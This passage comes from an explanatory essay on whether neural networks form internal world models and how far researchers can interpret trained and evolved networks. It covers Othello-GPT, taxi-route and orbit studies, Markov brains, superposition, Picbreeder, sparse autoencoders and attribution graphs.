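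In 2024 another group traced how Othello-GPT computes the board and described the process as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rules that each cover a particular pattern. This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, because a network can keep track of the position and use it while updating it through many special cases instead of one general rule. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello test with seven families of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and presents its results as more direct evidence that such models represent the board.

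Language models seem to encode some facts about the real world in a similarly simple form. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2. This was mainly a probing study, so it is weaker evidence about what the model uses than the Othello edits are.

### Plans inside an agent trained without a model

Unlike choosing a legal move, solving a Sokoban puzzle takes foresight. The player has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding success. Their method was model-free, meaning that they neither gave the network a model of how moves change the puzzle nor trained it to predict the results of moves. The network still solved more puzzles when it had extra time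 before its first move, as one would expect if it were planning.

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plans. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted both much better from the network's activity than from the picture of the puzzle alone.

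The researchers could then watch a plan form before the agent moved. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be bad. By adding the probes' directions to the activity at particular squares, the researchers could usually get the agent to take a longer route than it would have chosen. The agent began to form plans at about the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra time.

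This is good evidence that an agent can learn to look ahead without anyone building in a model. However, the engineers helped by giving the network a design that suits planning on a grid. Its layers kept the puzzle's grid layout, and it repeated its calculation several times before each move. The experiment also reveals the agent's plans more clearly than it reveals whatever the agent encodes about the effects of pushing a box.

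### Good directions and an impossible map

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first explain why predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because hardly any columns are full until near the end.

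The researchers therefore tested whether networks could tell apart situations that only become different later. They trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each route gave the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. The starts and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes between them in three ways: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random routes.

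One test used two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. In the other test, the routes ended in different situations, so the network should accept some continuations after one route but not the other. A network counted as accepting a continuation if it gave each turn a probability above 1 percent.

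| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Same situation treated alike | Real differences found | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

All three networks do very well on the usual measures. The first found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of start and destination. But it handled detours badly. When the researchers gave each of its turns a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so about a third of routes would include a detour. The network probably failed on most of those.

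Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the third network's routes implied. Their software used real streets whenever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets that ran in physically impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were more than occasional random errors.

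Some of the scoring is stricter than it looks. Training on shortest routes doesn't reward a network for giving a legal but pointless turn even a 1 percent probability, and this lowers the network's score for finding real differences whether or not it confuses two places. In the test of identical situations, a pair counted as a failure if the network treated even one continuation differently. The failures on detours are harder to excuse, although the detours also put the first two networks in situations that were absent from their training.

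*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with 48-layer networks and found that depth helped a great deal, while wider layers made almost no difference. It also excluded trips that required longer planning than the training data, because a network that plans badly may produce impossible turns to compensate. Depth can't be the whole explanation, however, since the network behind the impossible map also had 48 layers. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) applies the same benchmark to networks that learn to predict several tokens at once, and describes it as useful for exposing failures that are hard to see one step at a time.

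The type of training data seems to matter a lot. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed both of their tests and coped when it was forced to change moves. The version trained on championship games failed, even though ordinary tests had shown little difference between the two. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules. But the championship version also trained on far fewer games, about 110,000 instead of 20 million, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the variety of moves.

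### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

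Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already encoded Newton's law should need only a few. But this one predicted the forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a very simple method the true masses and positions instead, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

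A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could have inferred the mass from the planet's path. The researchers reduced this problem by including two correct forces from each test system in the extra training. After that, only the distance varied within a system, and the network still failed.

They reached a similar conclusion about Othello. When they trained a network further to reproduce the board, it often got discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that the network recovers "enough of" the board for its task. But the earlier training did help with other tasks. An Othello-GPT-type network could learn to identify which player had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the same network without that training. So it had learned something about the board that carried over, even if it wasn't the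 full position.

Two groups challenged the orbit result in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original study encoded positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random initial code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. The released network had learned this only roughly, and in its codes a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without a good measure of position, a network can't calculate distance or a force that depends on it.

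Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. What their network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. The network given 100 positions, which had learned something like Kepler's account, made more accurate predictions.

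The result with two positions is less surprising than it sounds. A planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a network that gets the next position right has to supply the third. All the planets in this experiment also orbited a sun of the same mass, which made two positions enough to determine the acceleration. In the original study, the suns had different masses. The experiment shows that researchers can get a network to encode forces if they restrict what it receives, but they had to know which restriction would favour Newton.

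Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that training a network further changes what the test is meant to measure. In their replication of the orbit experiment, the extra training made the network discard information about speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. A linear probe of the unchanged network recovered the inverse-square pattern of gravity with correlations above 0.9, but after further training the correlation could fall to about 0.05. The test can also overstate what a network had learned. Their networks had failed to learn a simulated supernova, yet further training still produced quite accurate estimates of energy because it had taught them the answer.

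The two sides are partly measuring different things. Internò and colleagues make a good case that failure after further training doesn't prove that a network never encoded the law. But as with other probes, the information theirs detects may not affect the network's predictions. And people often train a network further to use it on a new physics problem, so it matters that the law didn't survive further training.

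Evidence about large language models is thinner and dates quickly. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. In 2025, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of planets in five solar systems, with ten correct values of the force in each, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and the models failed to connect them with Newton's law, which any of them could have stated on request. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

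### What would tell a world model from a collection of shortcuts

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate the current state of a world from the rules by which it changes. The Othello edits concern a state, the position of the discs, while the street map and the law of gravitation are closer to rules. The taxi networks did well on state, since a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from them, but much worse on rules. A network may thus represent where a taxi is without coherently representing where it could go next.

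How complete a world model must be depends partly on how the term is defined. Zhu says that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment, only what is useful for prediction and decisions. By that standard, a representation of "enough of" an Othello board counts as a world model, but what is enough for listing legal moves may not be enough for counting discs.

The most telling experiment would change one fact inside the network and check which routes change. Researchers would find the activity or weights that encode a particular bridge in a taxi network, then edit them to close it. If the network uses a map, that one edit should divert every route that used the bridge, including routes the researchers didn't look at when they designed the edit, and leave all other routes alone. Arnold and colleagues expected the same of a brain that represents its world. A network that relies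 on a collection of shortcuts would need a separate edit for each group of routes.

The researchers could also take two routes that lead to the same intersection, copy the network's activity from one to the other, and check that the directions to a given destination stay correct. They should stay correct if the network stores the intersection itself, however the taxi got there. A network might pass these tests for some bridges and intersections and fail them for others, which would mean it has a model of part of the city and shortcuts for the rest. The taxi network that learned from random routes seems to be such a mixture, since it handled frequent detours well but treated identical situations differently half the time.

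Good performance under ordinary conditions can't settle whether a network represents the world, because enough shortcuts can cover any fixed set of cases. Failures on detours are more informative, but they may come from poor planning rather than a poor map. This is why the editing experiments on Othello are valuable, although Othello is a tiny world whose state researchers can write down in full. Nobody has a complete description of the world that language models are trained on, so researchers can test those models only for representations of particular parts of it.

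### Whether the states mean anything to the network

Even if a network uses its internal board, someone could object that the board means something only to the people who read it. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière named this worry the vector grounding problem in 2023. It applies Harnad's question about symbols to vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks compute with.

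Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding, such as a connection to the senses or agreement between speakers about what a word means. They argue that only referential grounding, in which a state refers to something in the world, solves the grounding problem. Adding a camera wouldn't guarantee this, because a network could learn to match picture vectors with caption vectors without either kind referring to anything.

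Mollo and Millière's own answer draws on teleological theories of content, which hold that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Text carries information about the world because people write about the world. The function is harder to establish, since predicting the next word seems to be a task about text. They suggest that later training can supply it, when people reward a model for answers that are true and not merely likely. They also think learning to predict text may be enough in limited domains, where a network can succeed only by keeping track of what the text is about.

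One objection is that raters can reward only what seems true to them, so the training may select for answers that please them. Another is that these functions depend on what the trainers intended, which a strict reader of the theory would not accept.

It's also unclear what Othello-GPT's states would refer to. Philosophers have long argued about whether the signal that makes a frog snap at a fly means "fly" or only "small dark moving thing", since either would explain why evolution favoured it. Similarly, training favoured whatever helped the network find legal moves, so a state that researchers read as "this disc is mine" might just as well mean "this disc can help trap others". The finding that networks recover only enough of the board for their task makes the second reading harder to dismiss.

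Others doubt that text can supply meaning at all. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the two people who use it. When one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the words with things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied to this kind of argument in 2024 that people can refer to elms without being able to recognise one, because they take the word from a community that can. They suggested that a language model's words might refer in the same way. This reply works better for the words a model produces than for its internal states, which don't belong to any shared language.

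The octopus example also includes a prediction about competence, which has held up poorly because current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Their success doesn't refute the claim about the octopus, which had only two people's messages to learn from, because the models have read vastly more text, including a lot about bears. But anyone who still denies that these models understand the word "bear" can't cite an inability to say anything useful about bears as evidence.

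## Why evolved and trained systems are hard to read

The researchers who found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT knew beforehand what to look for. Without that knowledge, even a complete description of a network may explain very little. For example, one can write out a small evolved network in full and still not know how it works.

### A brain in eight equations

Marstaller and colleagues took a Markov brain that had mastered the block-catching task and recorded how each combination of node states led to the next. A program then converted the record into formulas that use only AND, OR and NOT. Of the 16 nodes, four were sensors and four did nothing. The other eight needed one equation each. The shortest was for node 6:

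6′ = NOT 4 AND (0 OR 6)

Each number is the current state of a node, and 6′ is the state of node 6 one step later. Node 0 is a sensor at one end of the agent. Node 6 looks like a simple memory, because once the sensor detects a block, it stays on until node 4 switches it off. But what it remembers depends on node 4:

4′ = (NOT 2 AND NOT 5) OR (2 AND 6)

Tracing the equations by hand shows that node 4 settles in the "on" position when the agent sees nothing, and this holds node 6 off. A block that first appears over sensor 0 can't switch node 6 on straight away. But sensor 2, on the other side of the blind spot, can switch node 4 off. If sensor 2 detects a block one step before sensor 0 does, sensor 0 can then switch node 6 on. Small blocks are too narrow to trigger these two sensors in consecutive steps, so node 6 seems to register a large block moving in one direction relative to the agent.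 However, sensor 1 can also switch node 4 off, three steps later, through nodes 12 and 5, so the same state of node 6 can have quite different causes. There are six more equations, one of which has five alternatives joined by OR.

Anyone who has the eight equations can predict every move the brain will make. Marstaller and colleagues nevertheless call such designs "epistemically opaque", which is Humphreys's term. Their reason is that nobody knows a practical general method for finding the simplest logic that does the same job. The equation for node 5 illustrates the problem. Two of its alternatives are

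(NOT 2 AND 10 AND NOT 12) OR (NOT 2 AND 10 AND 12 AND NOT 14)

The "12" in the second can go, because the first already covers the cases where node 12 is off. The combination "NOT 2 AND 10" also appears in the equations for nodes 10 and 14, so a circuit could compute it once and use it in all three. But one saving can prevent another, so a program that always takes the next available saving may not find the smallest circuit. Proving that a circuit is the smallest would require ruling out every smaller one. The eight equations use 11 nodes, and there are more than 10⁴⁵ ways to connect 20 two-input gates to 11 signals and to each other, although many are duplicates.

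Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that every method for finding the smallest circuit that produces a given table of outputs must be slow. One reason is that a fast method would break much of modern cryptography, which relies on small circuits whose output looks random. The method could distinguish that output from random data by finding the small circuit that produced it.

This describes how the difficulty grows as circuits get larger. It doesn't rule out simplifying one particular brain with eight equations. Even the smallest version might not explain what node 6 is for. Someone would still have to connect the nodes with blocks and directions, much as Zednik's engineer needs to know what a network's variables stand for as well as what its weights are.

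The brain's history adds to the difficulty. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes a brain that listened to a repeating tone. All 15 of its nodes were off before the first tone, which turned nine of them on. Its response to the next tone depended on this new pattern, so we can't say what a tone does to this brain without knowing what it has heard before.

### Information that no single node holds

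It would be easier to interpret a network if each fact had its own node. But a pair of nodes can hold a fact that neither holds alone. Suppose node A is on or off at random, like a coin flip. Node B copies A if the block is moving left, and does the opposite of A if the block is moving right. B is then the "exclusive or" (XOR) of A and the direction:

| Direction | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
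| Left | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so someone who sees only A or only B can't tell which way the block is moving. Each node alone carries 0 bits about the direction, but together they carry 1 bit, because they match when the block is moving left and differ when it is moving right.

Marstaller and colleagues point out that pairs of nodes in their networks can represent more about a fact than the two nodes do separately. Calculating R for the whole network would detect this information but not locate it, so they would have to check combinations of nodes. Ten internal nodes form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of any size, and there are 115,975 ways to divide them into separate groups. A network with 1,000 nodes has about half a million pairs and 166 million sets of three.

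Switching nodes off wouldn't solve the problem either. Disabling either A or B would destroy the information about direction, so an experimenter might conclude that each node stores it. A linear probe would also miss the information, for the same reason that linear probes had trouble with black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

The 2017 guide to Markov brains reports that they don't evolve to keep one piece of information in one node. Instead, groups of nodes jointly represent facts, usually compound ones. A group might, for example, respond to a large block on the left without any node standing for "large" or "left". Selection doesn't penalise a network for this, since it acts only on the agent's score.

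### More features than units

A network can store more features than it has units by overlapping several features in the same units, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied superposition in networks small enough to draw.

Suppose a network has two units but needs to keep track of three features of a picture: fur, wheels and leaves. It can't give each feature its own unit. But if we plot the activity of the two units on a flat sheet of paper, it can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

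| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Leaves | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activity by the number in that feature's row and adds the two products. If the picture contains only fur, the activity is (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the others. The network replaces negative readings with 0, so it gets all three right. If the picture contains both fur and wheels, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is only 0.5. If all three features are present, their activities cancel out and the network detects nothing.

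This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1 percent of pictures, only about one in a hundred pictures that contain any of them will contain more than one. Elhage and colleagues found that when features were common, a trained network with two units and five features kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When features were rare, it kept all five and arranged their directions like the corners of a pentagon.

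The units are confusing to examine one at a time. Unit 1 responds to fur, wheels and leaves, so it has no single meaning, even though each feature has a definite direction. Larger networks have room for more of these directions, which can far outnumber the units. Researchers have developed methods for recovering them, but examining the units alone doesn't show which directions matter.

### Smeared representations and noise

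In 2018, Hintze and colleagues examined whether some kinds of network share their nodes more than others. They evolved 400 populations of each of three types on a version of the block task: Markov brains, simple recurrent neural networks, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with extra machinery for retaining information. Markov brains produced a perfect agent most often, in 154 populations, and LSTMs least often, in 64. The researchers compared the representations of perfect agents only.

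The researchers measured how many bits of information each internal node carried about the block's size, direction and position. They calculated each node's "smearedness" by taking the smaller number of bits for each pair of facts and adding up the results. For example, a node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about position and 0.3 about size scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A node that carries information about only one fact scores 0. A second score used the same method to measure how far each fact was spread over different nodes. On both scores, Markov brains were the least smeared and the simple recurrent networks the most.

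In the LSTMs, the nodes that represented a given fact also kept changing over the generations, so a correct description of one network might not have applied to its descendants. In Markov brains, particular nodes came to represent direction early on.

To test the effect of noise, the researchers randomly replaced some sensor readings and ran each brain 20 times at every noise level. Noise impaired the Markov brains least and the simple recurrent networks most. Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make a network vulnerable to noise, but their evidence is weak. They fitted a line to three points, the averages for the three types of network. The types also differ in other ways that could matter. Markov brains have sparse wiring and logic gates that work with zeros and ones, while the other two have nearly all their nodes connected and use continuous values. Comparing networks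 of the same type that differ in how smeared their representations are would be more convincing.

The score has limits too. If every number of bits doubles, so does the score, so a network may score higher only because it represents more information. The score would also be 0 for the pair of nodes in the XOR example, even though they are about as hard to read as two nodes can be.

Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that they evolved all of their networks and tested none trained by gradient descent, so the results may not apply to image classifiers or language models, which are trained that way. They also suggest that smearing could explain catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones, but they didn't test this.

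### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site produced the next generation by mutating the neural networks that drew them. Each network drew a single picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving that pixel's colour as output. This makes the networks unusually easy to inspect, because one can also display any unit as a picture by colouring each pixel according to how active the unit is there.

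Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared a Picbreeder network that draws a skull with a second network that learned to draw the same skull by gradient descent. They first rearranged the Picbreeder network into layers without changing what it computes. Then they trained the same architecture from random weights for 100,000 steps, after which the two skulls looked the same.

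The two networks looked very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and later units built on it. The whole network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's internal patterns were irregular, with no symmetry until the final output. Changing some individual weights in the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, whereas changing individual weights in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

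Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It's fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, separately in several places, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that ought to be independent. If large models are like this, interpreting them will take much more work, since finding out how a network draws the left eye socket would tell us little about how it draws the right one.

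The trained network might still have tidy features, but in directions that don't line up with its units. To check this, the researchers rotated the activity of each layer onto new axes, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They also varied the weights in random directions, and the picture still lost its structure. These checks are reasonable, but they can't rule out superposition. For example, no rotation can put three directions that are 120 degrees apart in a plane on separate axes, because a plane has only two axes.

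The two networks' different histories also matter. Picbreeder's users looked for interesting offspring, so a network whose mutations made sense to people was more likely to have descendants. Nothing in the second network's training rewarded it for being easy to vary. Arnold and colleagues would have predicted roughly this, since they argued that selection favours tidy internal structure when behaviour has to change.

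Kumar and colleagues also attribute much of the difference to the route each search took. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull. In a 2011 experiment they cite, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley aimed Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm at a fixed picture, and it produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. A fixed target may therefore lead to messy networks with either method, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution makes neater networks than gradient descent.

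The evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that correct answers don't prove the underlying problem has gone. This is fair, since the trained network's skull looked perfect even though its internal representation was fractured. But showing that a language model is fractured would require finding the separate mechanisms inside it, because wrong answers alone don't prove it.

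### Can gradient descent produce tidier networks?

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that trained networks can sometimes develop clearer internal structure. They trained networks to draw the Picbreeder pictures and repeatedly removed units that were near-duplicates of others, retraining after each round. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed much clearer symmetry. Removing as many weights by other standard methods had no comparable effect. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number varied by picture.

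One study scored a network by changing each weight slightly and using an image-recognition model to check whether the resulting picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score was the share of weights that passed. A weight that barely affects the picture also passes, so the score partly measures how insensitive the network is to changes, as well as how well organised it is.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training goal instead. They added a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first. Besides doing its task, the first network must keep its activity easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. When it learned to draw a butterfly this way, its internal patterns better reflected the butterfly's structure.

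They also tried the method on division modulo 97, arithmetic that uses only the numbers from 0 to 96. Networks trained on such problems often memorise the examples quickly and learn to solve new ones only much later, which researchers call grokking. In one ordinary run, the network learned the training examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the rest. With the added network, the typical number of steps needed fell by a factor of about 12. This counts only the main network's steps, so the reduction in total computing may be smaller.

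*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) suggests why a network's tidiness may matter even to people who aren't trying to read it. Two networks can agree on all observed data and still respond differently when something inside them changes, as happens in further training.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by training networks on only part of a picture. In one test, they gradually changed the target so that the skull's mouth opened, then changed it back, and repeated this 30 times. The Picbreeder networks preserved the parts left out of training better than networks trained by gradient descent, whose pictures slowly degraded.

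A simpler example from the same paper is a network that draws a V, with one weight that sets the slope of both arms. Training it to flatten the right arm can flatten the left arm too, and training it back can restore both. If the network instead has separate but entangled machinery for each arm, training on the right arm may bend the left one out of shape.

The advantage has limits. The Picbreeder network also forgot a lot when the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side, which doesn't fit how the network organises a face. In the V example, the tidy networks also needed the target to change in small steps. Adding spare units to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more, presumably because training turned the new units into shortcuts. These results give some support to what Hintze and colleagues had suspected about forgetting, but the networks are tiny, and Lehman and Stanley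 also co-wrote the original paper on the skull.

### Thompson's circuit

All of these networks are software, so a list of their parts and connections can describe them completely, but such a list may not fully describe evolved hardware. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a chip whose connections a computer could rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 logic cells and no clock. This seems nearly impossible, because the cells react within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

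After several thousand generations, the circuit did the job almost perfectly with fewer than 40 of the cells. Some of these cells had no path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. The design also worked less well on a different part of the chip and was sensitive to temperature. It apparently depended on electrical effects in that particular piece of silicon, which the wiring diagram doesn't show.

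Engineers normally avoid such effects because they need designs that work on every chip. Thompson's scoring rule measured only how well a circuit distinguished the tones on the chip he was using, so the evolved circuits could rely on anything that helped.

### Bloat

Evolution also leaves behind parts that do nothing. In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by mutating them and swapping pieces between them, programs tend to keep growing long after they have stopped improving. Researchers call this bloat. A program might contain x + (y − y) where x would do, or a long calculation whose result it never uses.

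One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Suppose a program has ten parts that matter and ten that don't, and each offspring differs from it in one random part. Half of the offspring will have a change in a part that matters. If the program has 190 useless parts instead of ten, only 5 percent will. A longer program therefore has more offspring that work as well as it does, even though it works no better than a shorter one. Another explanation is that there are many more long programs than short ones that do the same thing, so a random search is more likely to find a long one.

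The first explanation doesn't apply well to Markov brains, because every site in the genome has its own chance of mutating, so a longer genome has more mutations. But in the 2013 experiment, a copy had a 5 percent chance of gaining an extra stretch of genome and only a 2 percent chance of losing one, so genomes tended to grow. Extra gates carry no penalty, so a brain with more components doesn't necessarily do more, as the 2017 guide warns. The extra material may still help evolution, since rewarding long genomes was one of the most effective bonuses Schossau and colleagues tried.

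Useless parts are probably the easiest obstacle to remove when reading an evolved system. Marstaller and colleagues could drop four nodes from the brain they studied because nothing ever wrote to them. Their test of forcing a node to stay on or off can reveal other useless nodes. But if two nodes can each do the same job, forcing either one alone doesn't change the agent's score, so both appear useless, and removing both will break the brain.

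## How far researchers can read trained and evolved systems

Several features can share the same units, so researchers have to separate the features before they can read a network. Since 2023 the most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers don't specify the directions in advance, so the autoencoder could reveal a feature that no one had thought of, which a probe can't do.

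### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the activity x of one layer and gives each direction dᵢ on its list a strength fᵢ, which is zero or positive. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ. Training adjusts both the directions and the rule for choosing strengths to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Every direction has length 1, and researchers choose the number λ. The first term grows when the reconstruction loses information. The second grows with the total strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at a time.

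The two-unit network represents fur as (1, 0), wheels as (−0.5, 0.87) and leaves as (−0.5, −0.87). The autoencoder receives only the network's activity, without these names or directions. If its list early in training consists of "up" and "down" for each unit, it can reconstruct the activity for a picture of wheels exactly, as 0.5 of "unit 1 down" plus 0.87 of "unit 2 up", for a total strength of 1.37. With the wheels direction itself in the list, it would need a strength of only 1. The same is true of leaves, so training tends to move the listed directions towards those the network uses, as long as the features rarely occur together. A person or a language model then looks at what activates each direction and names it.

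The penalty can also produce misleading features. Suppose a language model represents both that a word starts with S and that the word is "short", in two directions at right angles. Describing "short" with both directions takes a total strength of 2, while a single direction that combines them takes only 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore use the combined direction and leave the "starts with S" feature off. David Chanin and colleagues found many such cases in 2024. Someone who relied on the "starts with S" feature would find that it worked on most S-words but failed on a few for no obvious reason.

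In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when the researchers set it to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. But autoencoders leave a lot out. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder that same year, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

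### Where the autoencoders fell short

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing ways to detect harmful requests from a model's activity, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples, and combinations of about 20 features fitted them but did worse on unfamiliar requests. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder had discarded information useful for detecting harmful requests. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap, and the team moved most of its effort to other methods.

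The test suits probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Autoencoders might still help people notice things they weren't looking for. But Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two methods on 113 datasets, including under conditions that should favour autoencoders, such as few examples or wrong labels, and found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage.

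In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. By this measure, the features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is probably because text itself contains rare, distinct items, namely words, and a random network passes these along. The features from random networks mostly responded to particular tokens, while trained networks also had more abstract ones. A high score therefore shows that a description fits the feature, but not that the network learned the feature.

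The same month, Lee Sharkey and nearly 30 colleagues published a long list of open problems in the field. Researchers don't agree on what a feature is, and have no guarantee that networks store everything as directions. Even a perfect list of features would describe what is active but not how the network computes it. Sharkey and colleagues also wanted more networks with known mechanisms to test the tools on, because an explanation can sound convincing but be wrong.

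### Attribution graphs

Researchers can study the computation by tracing how features affect one another on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained 30 million sparse features to replace the model's ordinary units. They then drew an attribution graph for each prompt, in which the points are active features and the arrows show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. They removed the points and arrows that had little effect on the output, and grouped similar features by hand.

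In one case the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line, although a model that produces one word at a time could have picked a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", several words before the rhyme.

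The graph describes the replacement features, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. In the original poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. These results are good evidence that the model sometimes plans a rhyme. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they can't tell whether the model had no plan or their tool missed it.

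Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. One reason is that the graphs don't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one position in the text to another. They reuse the original model's attention pattern without showing how it was computed, so if the important step was selecting which earlier word to draw information from, the graph leaves it out. The graphs also contain "error" points, which nobody can interpret, for activity that the features fail to reproduce.

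### Reading what a model is disposed to say

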